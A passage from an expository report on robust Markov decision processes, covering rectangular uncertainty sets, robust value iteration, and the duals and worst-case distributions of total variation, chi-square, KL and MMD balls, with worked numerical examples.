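# Divergence-ball and kernel-based uncertainty sets in robust Markov decision processes, and the difficulty of using them without a model

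## Markov decision processes, worst-case planning and learning from samples

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical model of repeated decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. Operations researchers have used it since the 1950s for problems such as inventory management, and it underlies reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. To solve an MDP, a planner needs the probability that each action leads to each outcome. People estimate these probabilities from records or take them from a simulator, and the estimates are always somewhat wrong. A robust MDP replaces the single list of probabilities with a collection of plausible lists, called the uncertainty set. The planner then looks for the course of action with the best worst-case result over that set.

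### The ordinary problem

An MDP has finitely many states and actions. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ earns the reward $r(s,a)$ and leads to state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$, where $P$ is the transition kernel. The discount factor $\gamma \in [0,1)$ multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

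The word "kernel" has two largely unrelated meanings in this report. A transition kernel is a table with one row of probabilities for each state-action pair. A kernel function measures the similarity between two points, such as two states, and statisticians use it to define distances between distributions.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It may depend on the whole history and may randomise. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, and a deterministic policy does not randomise. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted total reward from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the first action is $a$ and later actions follow $\pi$.

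Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, uses a small example with a start state $s_0$, a good state G and a bad state B. From $s_0$, the first action leads to G with probability $p$ and otherwise to B; the second action swaps the two probabilities. Every action from G or B leads back to $s_0$. Leaving G gives a reward of 1, and all other rewards are zero. The process therefore visits $s_0$ every other step, and a policy's value depends only on how often it reaches G from there. If the policy reaches G with probability $q$ on each visit, the value of $s_0$ is $\gamma q/(1-\gamma^2)$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $p=0.8$, this value is about 3.79 for always choosing the first action and about 0.95 for always choosing the second. The optimal Q-value of the second action at $s_0$, which assumes choosing it once and the first action ever after, is about 3.25.

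Planning rests on the Bellman operator, which turns one table of guesses $Q$ into another:

$$(TQ)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

The Q-function of the best policy, $Q^*$, is the only table that the operator leaves unchanged. Each application multiplies the largest error in the table by at most $\gamma$, so a planner can find $Q^*$ by value iteration, which starts from any table and applies the operator repeatedly. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) gives a number of sweeps that grows with $1/(1-\gamma)$ and only logarithmically with the required accuracy. Choosing the action with the highest $Q^*$ value in each state gives a stationary, deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state.

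### The worst case as a game

All of this takes $P$ as known. An error in $P$ does not stay where it is. Under a stationary policy with state-to-state transition matrix $L$ and reward vector $r$, the values are $(I-\gamma L)^{-1}r$, and through that inverse a mistake in one row changes the value of every state from which the process can reach it. The robust problem therefore optimises against a set $\mathcal P$ of kernels:

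$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\;R(\pi,P),$$

where $R(\pi,P)$ is the expected discounted reward under policy $\pi$ and kernel $P$.

Researchers often read this as a zero-sum game. The decision maker commits to a policy, and an opponent called "nature" sees it and picks the most damaging kernel in the set. The game is a way to obtain a guarantee and does not require believing that the world is hostile. If the true kernel lies in $\mathcal P$, the real return cannot fall below the game's value. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) made the guarantee statistical by using an observed history to build the set as a confidence region that contains the unknown parameters with probability $1-\beta$. Their policy then achieves its worst-case value or better with at least that confidence.

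In the example, suppose the data show only that $p$ lies between 0.3 and 0.8. The worst case for the first action is $p=0.3$, which makes the start worth 1.42. The worst case for the second is $p=0.8$, which makes it worth 0.95. A decision maker who tosses a fair coin at every visit to choose between them reaches G half the time whatever $p$ is, which makes the start worth 2.37. This randomised policy is the best available here, although an ordinary MDP never requires randomisation.

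That result depends on a single number governing both actions. Suppose instead that nature can set the chance of reaching G separately for each action, within the same ranges as before, 0.3 to 0.8 for the first and 0.2 to 0.7 for the second. It will choose the bottom of each range. The coin toss then reaches G only a quarter of the time, and always choosing the first action, at 1.42, is best again.

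### Rectangularity

Rectangularity is the name for that freedom. A set is (s,a)-rectangular if it is a product of separate sets, one per state-action pair:

$$\mathcal P=\prod_{(s,a)}\mathcal P_{s,a}.$$

Nature can then choose each row of the table independently. A set is s-rectangular if it is a product over states only, $\mathcal P=\prod_s\mathcal P_s$. Rows for different actions in the same state may then depend on each other, but rows for different states remain independent. The coin-toss version of the example is s-rectangular, and the version with separate ranges is (s,a)-rectangular. Every (s,a)-rectangular set is also s-rectangular. A set is neither when one unknown quantity affects several states, as floor friction affects a robot wherever it stands.

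The usual (s,a)-rectangular set is a ball around the nominal model, which is the kernel that generates the data (or in practice an estimate of it). The set $\mathcal P_{s,a}$ contains every next-state distribution within a chosen radius of the nominal row. There are many ways to measure this distance, and the choice determines which distributions the set contains.

Yang, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes*, note that a deterministic policy suffices under (s,a)-rectangularity, while an s-rectangular problem may require a random one, as in the coin-toss example. Convexity affects whether a policy can gain from using the history. Suppose $p$ is permanently fixed at either 0 or 1. A decision maker can toss a coin on the first visit, see where the process lands, and from then on choose the action that leads to G. That policy is worth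 4.29, against 2.37 for the best stationary one. If nature may also pick the values in between, the advantage disappears, because at $p=\tfrac12$ neither action is better and there is nothing useful to learn. Grand-Clément proves more generally that for closed, convex, s-rectangular sets, some stationary policy is optimal even among those that use the whole history. For (s,a)-rectangular sets, the same holds without convexity.

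Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, observe that rectangularity can produce highly conservative policies, although fully general uncertainty sets are intractable.

A robust model must also specify whether nature keeps one kernel throughout or can choose a new one on each visit to a state. In most applications, the probabilities are fixed but unknown to the planner, which is the first case. The recursive methods below most naturally describe the second. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, showed that a stationary policy has the same worst-case value in both cases, because nature's most damaging response to such a policy is a fixed kernel. For discounted problems with a finite horizon, Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, found that the gap between the two cases vanishes geometrically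 as the horizon grows.

### The robust Bellman operator

For an (s,a)-rectangular set, the robust Bellman operator replaces the expected next value with its minimum over the set:

$$(\mathcal T Q)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

(If rewards depend on the next state as well, they move inside the minimum, since the expected reward then varies with $p$.) For an s-rectangular set nature's best choice depends on how the policy mixes its actions, so each state poses a small game of its own:

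$$(\mathcal T V)(s)=\max_{\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\;\min_{P_s\in\mathcal P_s}\;\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Bigl(r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_s(s'\mid a)V(s')\Bigr).$$

The robust operator is a contraction, like the ordinary one. If two tables $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ differ by at most $d$ in any entry, then their best entries in each state, $\max_{a'}Q_1(s',a')$ and $\max_{a'}Q_2(s',a')$, also differ by at most $d$, and so do the averages of those best entries under any single distribution. If $p$ is the worst distribution for $Q_2$, the minimum for $Q_1$ is at most the average for $Q_1$ under $p$, which is at most $d$ above the minimum for $Q_2$. Swapping the tables gives the same bound in the other direction, so the two minima differ by at most $d$. The operator multiplies these minima by the discount factor $\gamma$, so its outputs differ by at most $\gamma d$. The operator therefore has exactly one fixed point, and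 applying it repeatedly converges to that point. With $\gamma=0.9$, 66 sweeps cut the error a thousandfold, however large the uncertainty set.

This argument works on any set for which the minimum exists, and Grand-Clément points out that the contraction does not need rectangularity. Rectangularity ensures that the fixed point is the value of the robust problem. When the set is a product, the minimisers that the operator finds separately for each pair together form a kernel in the set. Suppose instead that the transitions from two states depend on the same parameter $p$, and that the worst case is $p=1$ for the first state and $p=0$ for the second. The operator uses both values at once, though no kernel in the set allows this. Value iteration still converges, but to the value for a larger, rectangular set, which is only a lower bound on the value of the original problem.

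Robust value iteration takes more computation than ordinary value iteration because the planner must solve the inner minimisation for every state-action pair in every sweep. For sets based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a common measure of how much two distributions differ, Nilim and El Ghaoui put the extra computation at a logarithmic factor in the accuracy. So robust planning is only slightly harder than ordinary planning when the planner has the nominal model and a suitable rectangular set.

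### Origins

Satia and Lave studied MDPs with uncertain transition probabilities in 1973. According to Iyengar, they confined these probabilities to a polytope without discussing how to construct one, and proposed an early form of robust policy iteration without showing that its evaluation step converges. Bagnell, Ng and Schneider returned to the problem in a 2001 technical report. According to Nilim and El Ghaoui, they stated the robust recursion but did not prove it.

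Two groups developed the modern theory at about the same time. Nilim and El Ghaoui proved the recursion and used it with uncertainty sets that were both statistically meaningful and computationally tractable. Iyengar took the idea of rectangularity from the economists Epstein and Schneider and built the theory around it. He credited Nilim and El Ghaoui with the tractable sets, but argued that they, like everyone before them, had missed the condition under which the recursion gives the right answer. Both journal versions appeared in 2005, Nilim and El Ghaoui's as *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. Wiesemann and colleagues later contributed their confidence regions, and Yang and colleagues credit them with the proof that the problem can be NP-hard when neither form of rectangularity holds.

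### Learning from samples

Unlike a planner, a learner starts with data instead of a table of probabilities. The difficulty of learning depends partly on how the data are collected, and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three arrangements. The least restrictive is a generative model, a simulator that the learner can query any number of times for a next state from any state and action. In online learning, the learner has to act and sees only the states its own actions lead to. The strictest version of this is a single trajectory without resets, where successive samples depend on each other and some states may rarely appear. In offline learning, the learner has a fixed log of someone else's decisions and cannot collect more data. Yang and colleagues give the example of designing a treatment policy for one hospital from another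 hospital's records. Those records are limited and also come from a different environment from the one where the policy will be used, a kind of mismatch that uncertainty sets are meant to address.

A model-based method counts how often each next state followed each state-action pair, stores the frequencies as an estimated kernel, and plans as if the estimate were correct. The robust version puts an uncertainty set around the estimate and runs robust value iteration. A model-free method learns values or a policy directly and never stores the kernel. One reason to prefer it is that it uses less memory. With 10,000 states and 10 actions, a full transition table has a billion entries and a Q-table has 100,000. But model-free methods can need more data, even without any robustness. Chen and colleagues report that model-based methods attain the best possible sample complexity in all three arrangements,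 while standard Q-learning falls short in some regimes. They also report that it remains open whether any model-free method can match the model-based ones throughout while keeping its memory advantage.

Q-learning is the classic model-free method. After taking action $a$ in state $s$ and observing the next state $s'$, the learner moves one entry of its table a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards a target:

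$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\bigl(r(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\bigr).$$

The target depends on a single random next state, so any one target may be far off, but its mean over $s'$ drawn from $P(\cdot\mid s,a)$ is exactly $(TQ)(s,a)$, the result of applying the Bellman operator to the current table. In the example, with $p=0.8$ and the table already correct, trying the first action at $s_0$ yields a target of 3.97 if the process lands in G and 3.07 if it lands in B. Weighted by 0.8 and 0.2, these average to 3.79, the true value. The learner doesn't need to know $p$, because the environment produces G four times out of five. If the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate and the learner keeps trying every action in every state, the noise averages out and the table approaches $Q^*$.

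This works because the ordinary Bellman operator averages over next states under the distribution that produces the data. The robust operator averages under the worst distribution in the set, and the learner has no samples from it.

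## How divergence balls and kernel-distance sets are defined and solved

The inner problem of robust value iteration is to find the distribution in the uncertainty set that gives the lowest mean of $V$, the current values of the next states. The way the set measures distance from the nominal next-state probabilities $p^0$ determines how hard this problem is and what the worst distribution looks like.

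This section uses one example throughout. An action leads to one of three next states, worth 10, 5 and 0, with nominal probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the nominal mean is 8. The task is to find how far the mean can fall when the uncertainty set has radius 0.1.

### Divergence balls

Most of the sets in use rest on an f-divergence. Take a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$ and define

$$D_f(p\,\|\,p^0)=\sum_{s'}p^0(s')\,f\!\left(\frac{p(s')}{p^0(s')}\right).$$

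The ratio inside $f$ is the factor by which $p$ makes the state $s'$ more or less likely than the nominal model does. If every ratio is 1, the divergence is zero. The divergence ball of radius $\rho$ is the set of all distributions $p$ with $D_f(p\,\|\,p^0)\le\rho$. Three choices of $f$ account for most of the literature:

- Total variation uses $f(t)=\tfrac12|t-1|$, which gives $\tfrac12\sum_{s'}|p(s')-p^0(s')|$.
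- Chi-square uses $f(t)=(t-1)^2$, which gives $\sum_{s'}(p(s')-p^0(s'))^2/p^0(s')$.
- KL uses $f(t)=t\log t$, which gives $\sum_{s'}p(s')\log\bigl(p(s')/p^0(s')\bigr)$.

Some papers define total variation with a factor of one half and others without it, which changes the worst-case values for a given radius. *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Large State Spaces* (Ramesh, Sessa and colleagues, 2023) and *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2024) include the factor, so the radius is the amount of probability that nature may move. *Robust φ-Divergence MDPs* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2022) leaves it out, so a radius of 0.1 lets nature move only 0.05. In the example, the worst-case mean is 7.0 with the factor and 7.5 without it. This report includes the factor. Other variations don't change the numbers. For example, *Robust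 φ-Divergence MDPs* writes KL with $f(t)=t\log t-t+1$, but the extra terms cancel because both distributions sum to one.

The same construction applies to random rewards. *A Finite Sample Complexity Bound for Distributionally Robust Q-learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2023) places one KL ball around the next-state distribution of each state-action pair and another, of the same radius, around its reward distribution. Nature chooses from the two balls independently, so the inner problem splits into two problems of the same form. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. Within a KL radius of 0.1, nature can raise the probability of a reward of 0 from 0.1 to about 0.26, which lowers the mean reward from 0.9 to about 0.74. If the nominal reward is deterministic, the KL ball contains only the nominal distribution, so nature cannot change the reward.

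### Replacing the search over distributions

Written directly, the inner problem has one unknown per next state. The dual form has one or two unknowns, however many states there are. To obtain it, attach a multiplier $\lambda\ge0$ to the radius constraint and a second multiplier $\eta$ to the requirement that the probabilities sum to one. With both multipliers fixed, nothing ties the states together any more, and each ratio $p(s')/p^0(s')$ has its own one-dimensional minimisation. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, state the result as

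$$\min_{p:\,D_f(p\|p^0)\le\rho}\mathbb E_p[V]=\sup_{\lambda\ge0,\;\eta}\left\{\eta-\lambda\rho-\lambda\,\mathbb E_{p^0}\!\left[f^\star\!\left(\frac{\eta-V}{\lambda}\right)\right]\right\},$$

where $f^\star(y)=\sup_{t\ge0}\{ty-f(t)\}$ is the convex conjugate of $f$. The worst-case distribution does not appear on the right-hand side, which contains only an expectation under the nominal model. Any choice of $\lambda$ and $\eta$ gives a lower bound on the worst-case mean. A planner who optimises them carelessly therefore errs on the side of pessimism.

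**Total variation.** Here the dual reduces to a search over one number:

$$\max_{\eta}\;\Bigl\{\mathbb E_{p^0}[\min(V,\eta)]-\rho\,\bigl(\eta-\min_{s'}V(s')\bigr)\Bigr\},$$

with $\eta$ between the lowest and the highest value. As $\eta$ rises, the expression changes at the rate $p^0(V>\eta)-\rho$, so the best $\eta$ is the value that the nominal model exceeds with probability about $\rho$. This matches what nature does. It takes probability $\rho$ away from the best next states, starting at the top, and gives all of it to the worst one. In the example it moves 0.1 from the state worth 10 to the state worth 0. The probabilities become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the mean is 7.0. The formula gives the same answer at $\eta=10$, where it equals $8-0.1\times10$.

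One term in this dual is not a nominal expectation. The minimum of $V$ runs over all states, including those that $p^0$ never reaches.

**Chi-square.** Let $\mu$ be the nominal mean. For any $p$ in the ball, the change in the mean is the nominal expectation of $(p/p^0-1)(V-\mu)$, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds its size by $\sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}_{p^0}(V)}$. The worst case reaches this bound when nature changes each probability in proportion to how far the state's value lies from the mean:

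$$p(s')=p^0(s')\left(1-\sqrt{\tfrac{\rho}{\mathrm{Var}_{p^0}(V)}}\;\bigl(V(s')-\mu\bigr)\right).$$

The nominal variance in the example is 11, so the worst-case mean is $8-\sqrt{1.1}\approx6.95$, reached at probabilities of about 0.567, 0.257 and 0.176. The worst-case mean over a chi-square ball is therefore the nominal mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation.

That formula fails once the radius is large enough to make some probability negative, which in the example happens above 2.75. The full dual handles such cases by clipping the high values:

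$$\max_\eta\;\Bigl\{\mathbb E_{p^0}[\min(V,\eta)]-\sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}_{p^0}(\min(V,\eta))}\Bigr\}.$$

(In the version printed by Ghosh and colleagues, the first term is the expectation of $\max(V-\eta,0)$. This must be a slip, since at $\eta=0$ that expression equals the nominal mean whatever the radius.)

### The KL dual, step by step

The KL case underlies much of the later work on learning, and a short argument proves it without the general theorem. Take any $\lambda>0$ and any $p$ in the ball. Since $\mathrm{KL}(p\|p^0)-\rho$ is at most zero, adding $\lambda$ times this quantity cannot raise the mean:

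$$\mathbb E_p[V]\;\ge\;\mathbb E_p[V]+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\|p^0)-\lambda\rho.$$

Now define a tilted version of the nominal distribution,

$$q_\lambda(s')=\frac{p^0(s')\,e^{-V(s')/\lambda}}{Z_\lambda},\qquad Z_\lambda=\mathbb E_{p^0}\bigl[e^{-V/\lambda}\bigr].$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $V(s')=-\lambda\log\bigl(q_\lambda(s')/p^0(s')\bigr)-\lambda\log Z_\lambda$. Substitute this for $V$ on the right-hand side of the inequality. The two logarithms containing $p^0$ combine, leaving

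$$\mathbb E_p[V]+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\|p^0)=\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\|q_\lambda)-\lambda\log Z_\lambda\;\ge\;-\lambda\log Z_\lambda,$$

because a KL divergence is never negative. So no distribution in the ball has a mean below $-\lambda\log Z_\lambda-\lambda\rho$, whichever $\lambda$ one picks.

It remains to show that some distribution attains the bound. Both inequalities become equalities if $p=q_\lambda$ and if $\lambda$ is such that $q_\lambda$ lies exactly on the edge of the ball. As $\lambda$ falls from infinity towards zero, $q_\lambda$ moves continuously from $p^0$ towards a distribution concentrated on the worst states, so a suitable $\lambda$ exists unless the ball is large enough to contain that extreme distribution. (In that case the worst-case mean is the lowest value the nominal model can reach, and the formula gives it in the limit $\lambda\to0$.) Therefore

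$$\min_{p:\,\mathrm{KL}(p\|p^0)\le\rho}\mathbb E_p[V]=\sup_{\lambda>0}\Bigl\{-\lambda\log\mathbb E_{p^0}\bigl[e^{-V/\lambda}\bigr]-\lambda\rho\Bigr\}.$$

Nature uses exponential tilting, which multiplies each nominal probability by $e^{-V/\lambda}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. The multiplier is smaller for better states. In the example, $\lambda$ is about 8.63, so the multipliers are about 0.31, 0.56 and 1. The tilted probabilities are about 0.51, 0.26 and 0.23, and the mean value is about 6.39.

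The KL ball allows a worse outcome here than the chi-square ball of the same radius. By a second-order expansion, the KL divergence is about half the chi-square divergence for distributions close to $p^0$, so a KL radius of 0.1 acts roughly like a chi-square radius of 0.2, which would give 6.52. This explains most of the gap, and the higher-order terms account for the rest.

Wang and colleagues apply the formula twice, once to rewards and once to next-state values, and obtain a robust Bellman operator that contains nominal expectations only:

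$$(\mathcal TQ)(s,a)=\sup_{\alpha>0}\Bigl\{-\alpha\log\mathbb E_{r}\bigl[e^{-r/\alpha}\bigr]-\alpha\rho\Bigr\}+\gamma\,\sup_{\lambda>0}\Bigl\{-\lambda\log\mathbb E_{s'}\bigl[e^{-\max_{a'}Q(s',a')/\lambda}\bigr]-\lambda\rho\Bigr\}.$$

The logarithm is outside the expectation, so estimating the formula from a few samples gives a biased answer, as Wang and colleagues note.

### Next states that the nominal model rules out

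Suppose the nominal probabilities were 0.8, 0.2 and 0, so the state worth 0 never occurs in training. A total variation ball can still move probability to that state. At radius 0.5 it contains the distribution 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, whose mean is 4. A KL or chi-square ball of any radius can only shift probability between the two states that already occur, so the mean never falls below 5.

A distribution $p$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $p^0$ if it gives zero probability to everything that $p^0$ gives zero probability. A divergence ball enforces this if $f$ grows faster than linearly. Putting probability $q$ on a state with a tiny nominal probability $\epsilon$ adds about $\epsilon f(q/\epsilon)$ to the divergence. This is about $q^2/\epsilon$ for chi-square and $q\log(q/\epsilon)$ for KL, and both go to infinity as $\epsilon$ shrinks to zero. For total variation it stays near $q/2$,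 because $f$ grows only linearly. Swapping $p$ and $p^0$ in the KL divergence gives the Burg entropy, which Ho and colleagues also treat. Its $f$ grows linearly, so its balls include distributions that put probability on states that $p^0$ gives zero probability.

The same arithmetic applies to states that are rare but not impossible. Suppose a disastrous next state has a nominal probability of one in a thousand. At radius 0.1, nature can raise that probability to 0.101 under total variation, to about 0.037 under KL, and to about 0.011 under chi-square. The three sets therefore give very different protection against rare disasters, even though all of them allow the disaster to become more likely.

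Opinions differ on whether absolute continuity is an advantage. It reduces the computation needed for planning, since Ho and colleagues can delete every next state with zero nominal probability before solving the inner problem. A grid world in which each move leads to one of four neighbouring cells then needs only four unknowns per row. Absolute continuity also removes the states for which a learner has no data. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, assume that every distribution in the set keeps to the nominal support. They observe that KL and chi-square balls satisfy this automatically, while total variation needs an extra condition. The drawback is that no KL or chi-square ball around the simulator includes real-world events that the simulator omits, such as a type of breakdown.

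### Distances built from test functions

An integral probability metric compares two distributions through the averages they give to a family $\mathcal F$ of test functions:

$$d_{\mathcal F}(p,q)=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\bigl\{\mathbb E_p[f]-\mathbb E_q[f]\bigr\}.$$

Two distributions are close if no function in the chosen family has very different means under them. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) notes that several familiar distances are special cases. The distance is total variation if the family contains all functions with values between 0 and 1, and the Kantorovich metric (the Wasserstein distance of order one) if it contains all functions that change by at most one unit per unit of distance.

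A Wasserstein ball limits the total cost of moving probability between states, where the cost grows with the distance between them. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Constraint*, Hou, Pang and colleagues (2020) stress that it does not require the distributions to share a support. Its dual form keeps the nominal distribution but moves each sampled next state to a nearby worse one, with a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of transport cost.

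Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a kernel function $k(x,x')$, which measures the similarity between states, to define its test functions. The kernel function must be symmetric and positive semidefinite, meaning that $\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_jk(x_i,x_j)$ is never negative for any points $x_i$ and weights $\alpha_i$. Weighted sums of the functions $k(x,\cdot)$, together with their limits, form a reproducing kernel Hilbert space $\mathcal H$. Its inner product gives a norm $\|f\|_{\mathcal H}$, which for the usual smooth kernel functions is small when $f$ varies gently. The test functions for MMD are the functions in $\mathcal H$ with norm at most one.

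Romao, Hota and Abate (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimal and Safe Control of Stochastic Systems*, explain why this family is convenient. Each distribution $p$ has a mean embedding, the average of $k(s',\cdot)$ over next states drawn from $p$, which is itself a member of $\mathcal H$. The expectation of any function in $\mathcal H$ is the inner product of that function with the embedding. The supremum in the definition then disappears, and the MMD between two distributions is the norm of the difference between their embeddings. With finitely many states it has a closed form,

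$$\mathrm{MMD}(p,q)=\sqrt{(p-q)^\top K\,(p-q)},$$

where $K$ is the table of similarities between states.

The inner problem becomes easy as well. If $V$ belongs to $\mathcal H$, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality shows that no distribution within MMD $\rho$ of the nominal one can lower the mean by more than $\rho\|V\|_{\mathcal H}$. When constants also belong to $\mathcal H$, this bound can be tightened. Adding a constant to all values shifts every mean equally, so one may subtract the most favourable constant first:

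$$\min_{p:\,\mathrm{MMD}(p,p^0)\le\rho}\mathbb E_p[V]\;\ge\;\mathbb E_{p^0}[V]-\rho\,\min_c\|V-c\|_{\mathcal H}.$$

On a finite state space with an invertible $K$, equality holds as long as the minimising $p$ has no negative entries.

The simplest kernel function treats states as either identical or unrelated, so $K$ is the identity matrix and MMD is the Euclidean distance between probability vectors. In the example, the best constant is the average of the three values, 5. Subtracting it leaves $(5,0,-5)$, whose norm is about 7.07, and the worst-case mean is about 7.29, at probabilities of about 0.629, 0.2 and 0.171. Without the requirement that probabilities sum to one, the penalty would use the norm of $(10,5,0)$ and the worst-case mean would be 6.88. Fast methods sometimes drop constraints of this sort. Ho and colleagues object to one earlier method because its worst-case "probabilities"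 can be negative or fail to sum to one, which can make the resulting policies too conservative.

The result changes when the kernel function assigns some similarity to different states. If the three states stand in a line, with similarity 0.5 between neighbours and 0.25 between the two ends, the penalty rises from 0.71 to 0.82 and the mean falls to about 7.18. Similar states are close together in this distance, so the same radius lets nature move more probability between them. Choosing the kernel function is therefore a modelling decision, like choosing the radius.

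These penalties do not depend on the nominal distribution, which enters the robust update only through the ordinary mean. *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (2025) uses the same property for balls in any $\ell_p$ norm, where the robust update is the ordinary one with a penalty that depends on $V$ alone. (For $p=2$ the ball is the MMD ball with the identity kernel. For $p=1$ the penalty is the radius times half the gap between the best and worst values, which gives the 7.5 above.) *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the related result that the worst-case transition kernel is a rank-one perturbation of the nominal one. This perturbation subtracts the same pattern of probabilities from every row of the table, scaled to that row's radius. Under a KL ball the shift differs from row to row,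 because tilting multiplies each row's existing probabilities.

These distances appeal to researchers working with large or continuous state spaces, where no table of probabilities exists. Romao and colleagues centre an MMD ball on an embedding estimated from recorded transitions. For each state and action, the estimate is a weighted sum over all the recorded next states, with weights that depend on how similar the recorded situations are to that state and action. They prove that some optimal policy for their problem is deterministic and depends only on the current state, but computing it still requires discretising the states and inputs. *Natural Actor-Critic for Robust Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed integral-probability-metric sets for large-scale robust learning. According to *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*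 (2026), such a set gives the robust Bellman operator a closed form when the value function is a weighted sum of features. The closed form includes a penalty on all the weights except one. Leaving out the weight of a constant feature makes sense, because that feature's expected value is the same under any transition probabilities.

### Why equal radii do not mean equal protection

The table shows the results for the example. The second column of numbers gives the radius each set needs to lower the mean to 7.0. The third column gives the smallest radius at which the set contains the distribution that puts all the probability on the worst state. The last column repeats the calculation at radius 0.1 with nominal probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0, which have a mean of 9.

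| Set | Worst-case mean at radius 0.1 | Radius for a mean of 7.0 | Radius for total collapse | Worst-case mean at radius 0.1, worst state never seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 7.00 | 0.100 | 0.90 | 8.00 |
| Chi-square | 6.95 | 0.091 | 9.00 | 8.37 |
| KL | 6.39 | 0.040 | 2.30 | 8.02 |
| MMD, identity kernel | 7.29 | 0.141 | 1.16 | 8.29 |

At a radius of 0.1, the KL ball lowers the decision maker's worst-case mean by 1.61 and the MMD ball lowers it by 0.71. Scaling the radii by a fixed factor would not make the balls equivalent. The chi-square radius must be a little more than twice the KL radius to bring the mean to 7.0, but almost four times as large for total collapse. The ranking also changes, with KL the harshest of the four in the first column and total variation the harshest in the last, where the KL and chi-square balls cannot reach the worst state.

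Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation by $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, so a total variation ball of radius 0.224 contains the whole KL ball of radius 0.1. The containment is loose, since the total variation ball allows a mean as low as 5.76. Total variation gives no such bound on KL divergence, because total variation balls can contain distributions at infinite KL divergence.

If an experiment finds one type of set "more robust" than another at the same numerical radius, the result therefore mostly reflects the difference in units. A fairer comparison would choose each radius by the same standard. Ho and colleagues mention two standards that planners use, statistical bounds on the estimation error and cross-validation.

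### The cost of planning with a known model

When the nominal table is known and the set is (s,a)-rectangular, each inner problem takes little computation. Under total variation or chi-square, sorting the next states by value takes most of the time. Under KL, the planner searches over $\lambda$ by bisection, and each trial value requires one pass through the row. An ordinary sweep already reads every entry of the table, about $S^2A$ numbers for $S$ states and $A$ actions, so robustness adds only logarithmic factors.

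Grand-Clément gives a stopping test that uses only computed quantities. If one more sweep changes no value by more than $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$, all values are within $\varepsilon$ of the robust optimum. The policy that is best against those values can lose up to $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is $18\varepsilon$ at a discount factor of 0.9. The other standard methods are harder to apply to robust MDPs. Policy iteration has to find the worst-case value of the current policy at each step, which means solving an MDP in which nature chooses the transitions. Linear programming works when each set is a polytope, as a total variation ball is, but Grand-Clément's linear programme has variables for each of the $A^S$ deterministic policies.

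Sets that are only s-rectangular are harder, because each state poses a game instead of a plain minimisation. Ho and colleagues study sets in which all actions in a state share one budget:

$$\sum_a D_f\bigl(p_{s,a}\,\|\,p^0_{s,a}\bigr)\le\kappa.$$

Nature can make the outcome of one action much worse or the outcomes of several slightly worse, but it cannot choose the worst case for every action at once, so the set is less pessimistic than separate balls of radius $\kappa$. General-purpose convex solvers can solve the resulting game, but Ho and colleagues describe them as prohibitively slow even for problems with hundreds of states.

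Their method searches for the value of the game, which by the minimax theorem is the lowest level $b$ to which nature can push every action's mean at once. For each trial level $b$, the algorithm computes the smallest divergence that brings each action's mean down to $b$, then adds these divergences up. If the total is at most $\kappa$, nature can achieve $b$ and the algorithm tries a lower level; otherwise it tries a higher one.

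Suppose the state in the example has a second action, with next-state probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and a mean of 7, and that the listed values already include rewards and discounting. The two actions share a KL budget of 0.1. Lowering both means to 6.5 or below requires a divergence of about 0.087 for the first action and 0.008 for the second, a total of 0.095, which is within the budget. Lowering them to 6.4 requires about 0.098 and 0.011, a total of 0.109, which exceeds it. The robust value of the state is therefore between 6.4 and 6.5, and repeatedly halving this interval gives the value to any desired precision. If each action had its own ball of radius 0.1, the robust value would be 6.39.

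The smallest divergence for a given level has its own dual. For KL it is

$$\max_{\alpha\ge0}\;\Bigl\{-\alpha b-\log\mathbb E_{p^0}\bigl[e^{-\alpha V}\bigr]\Bigr\},$$

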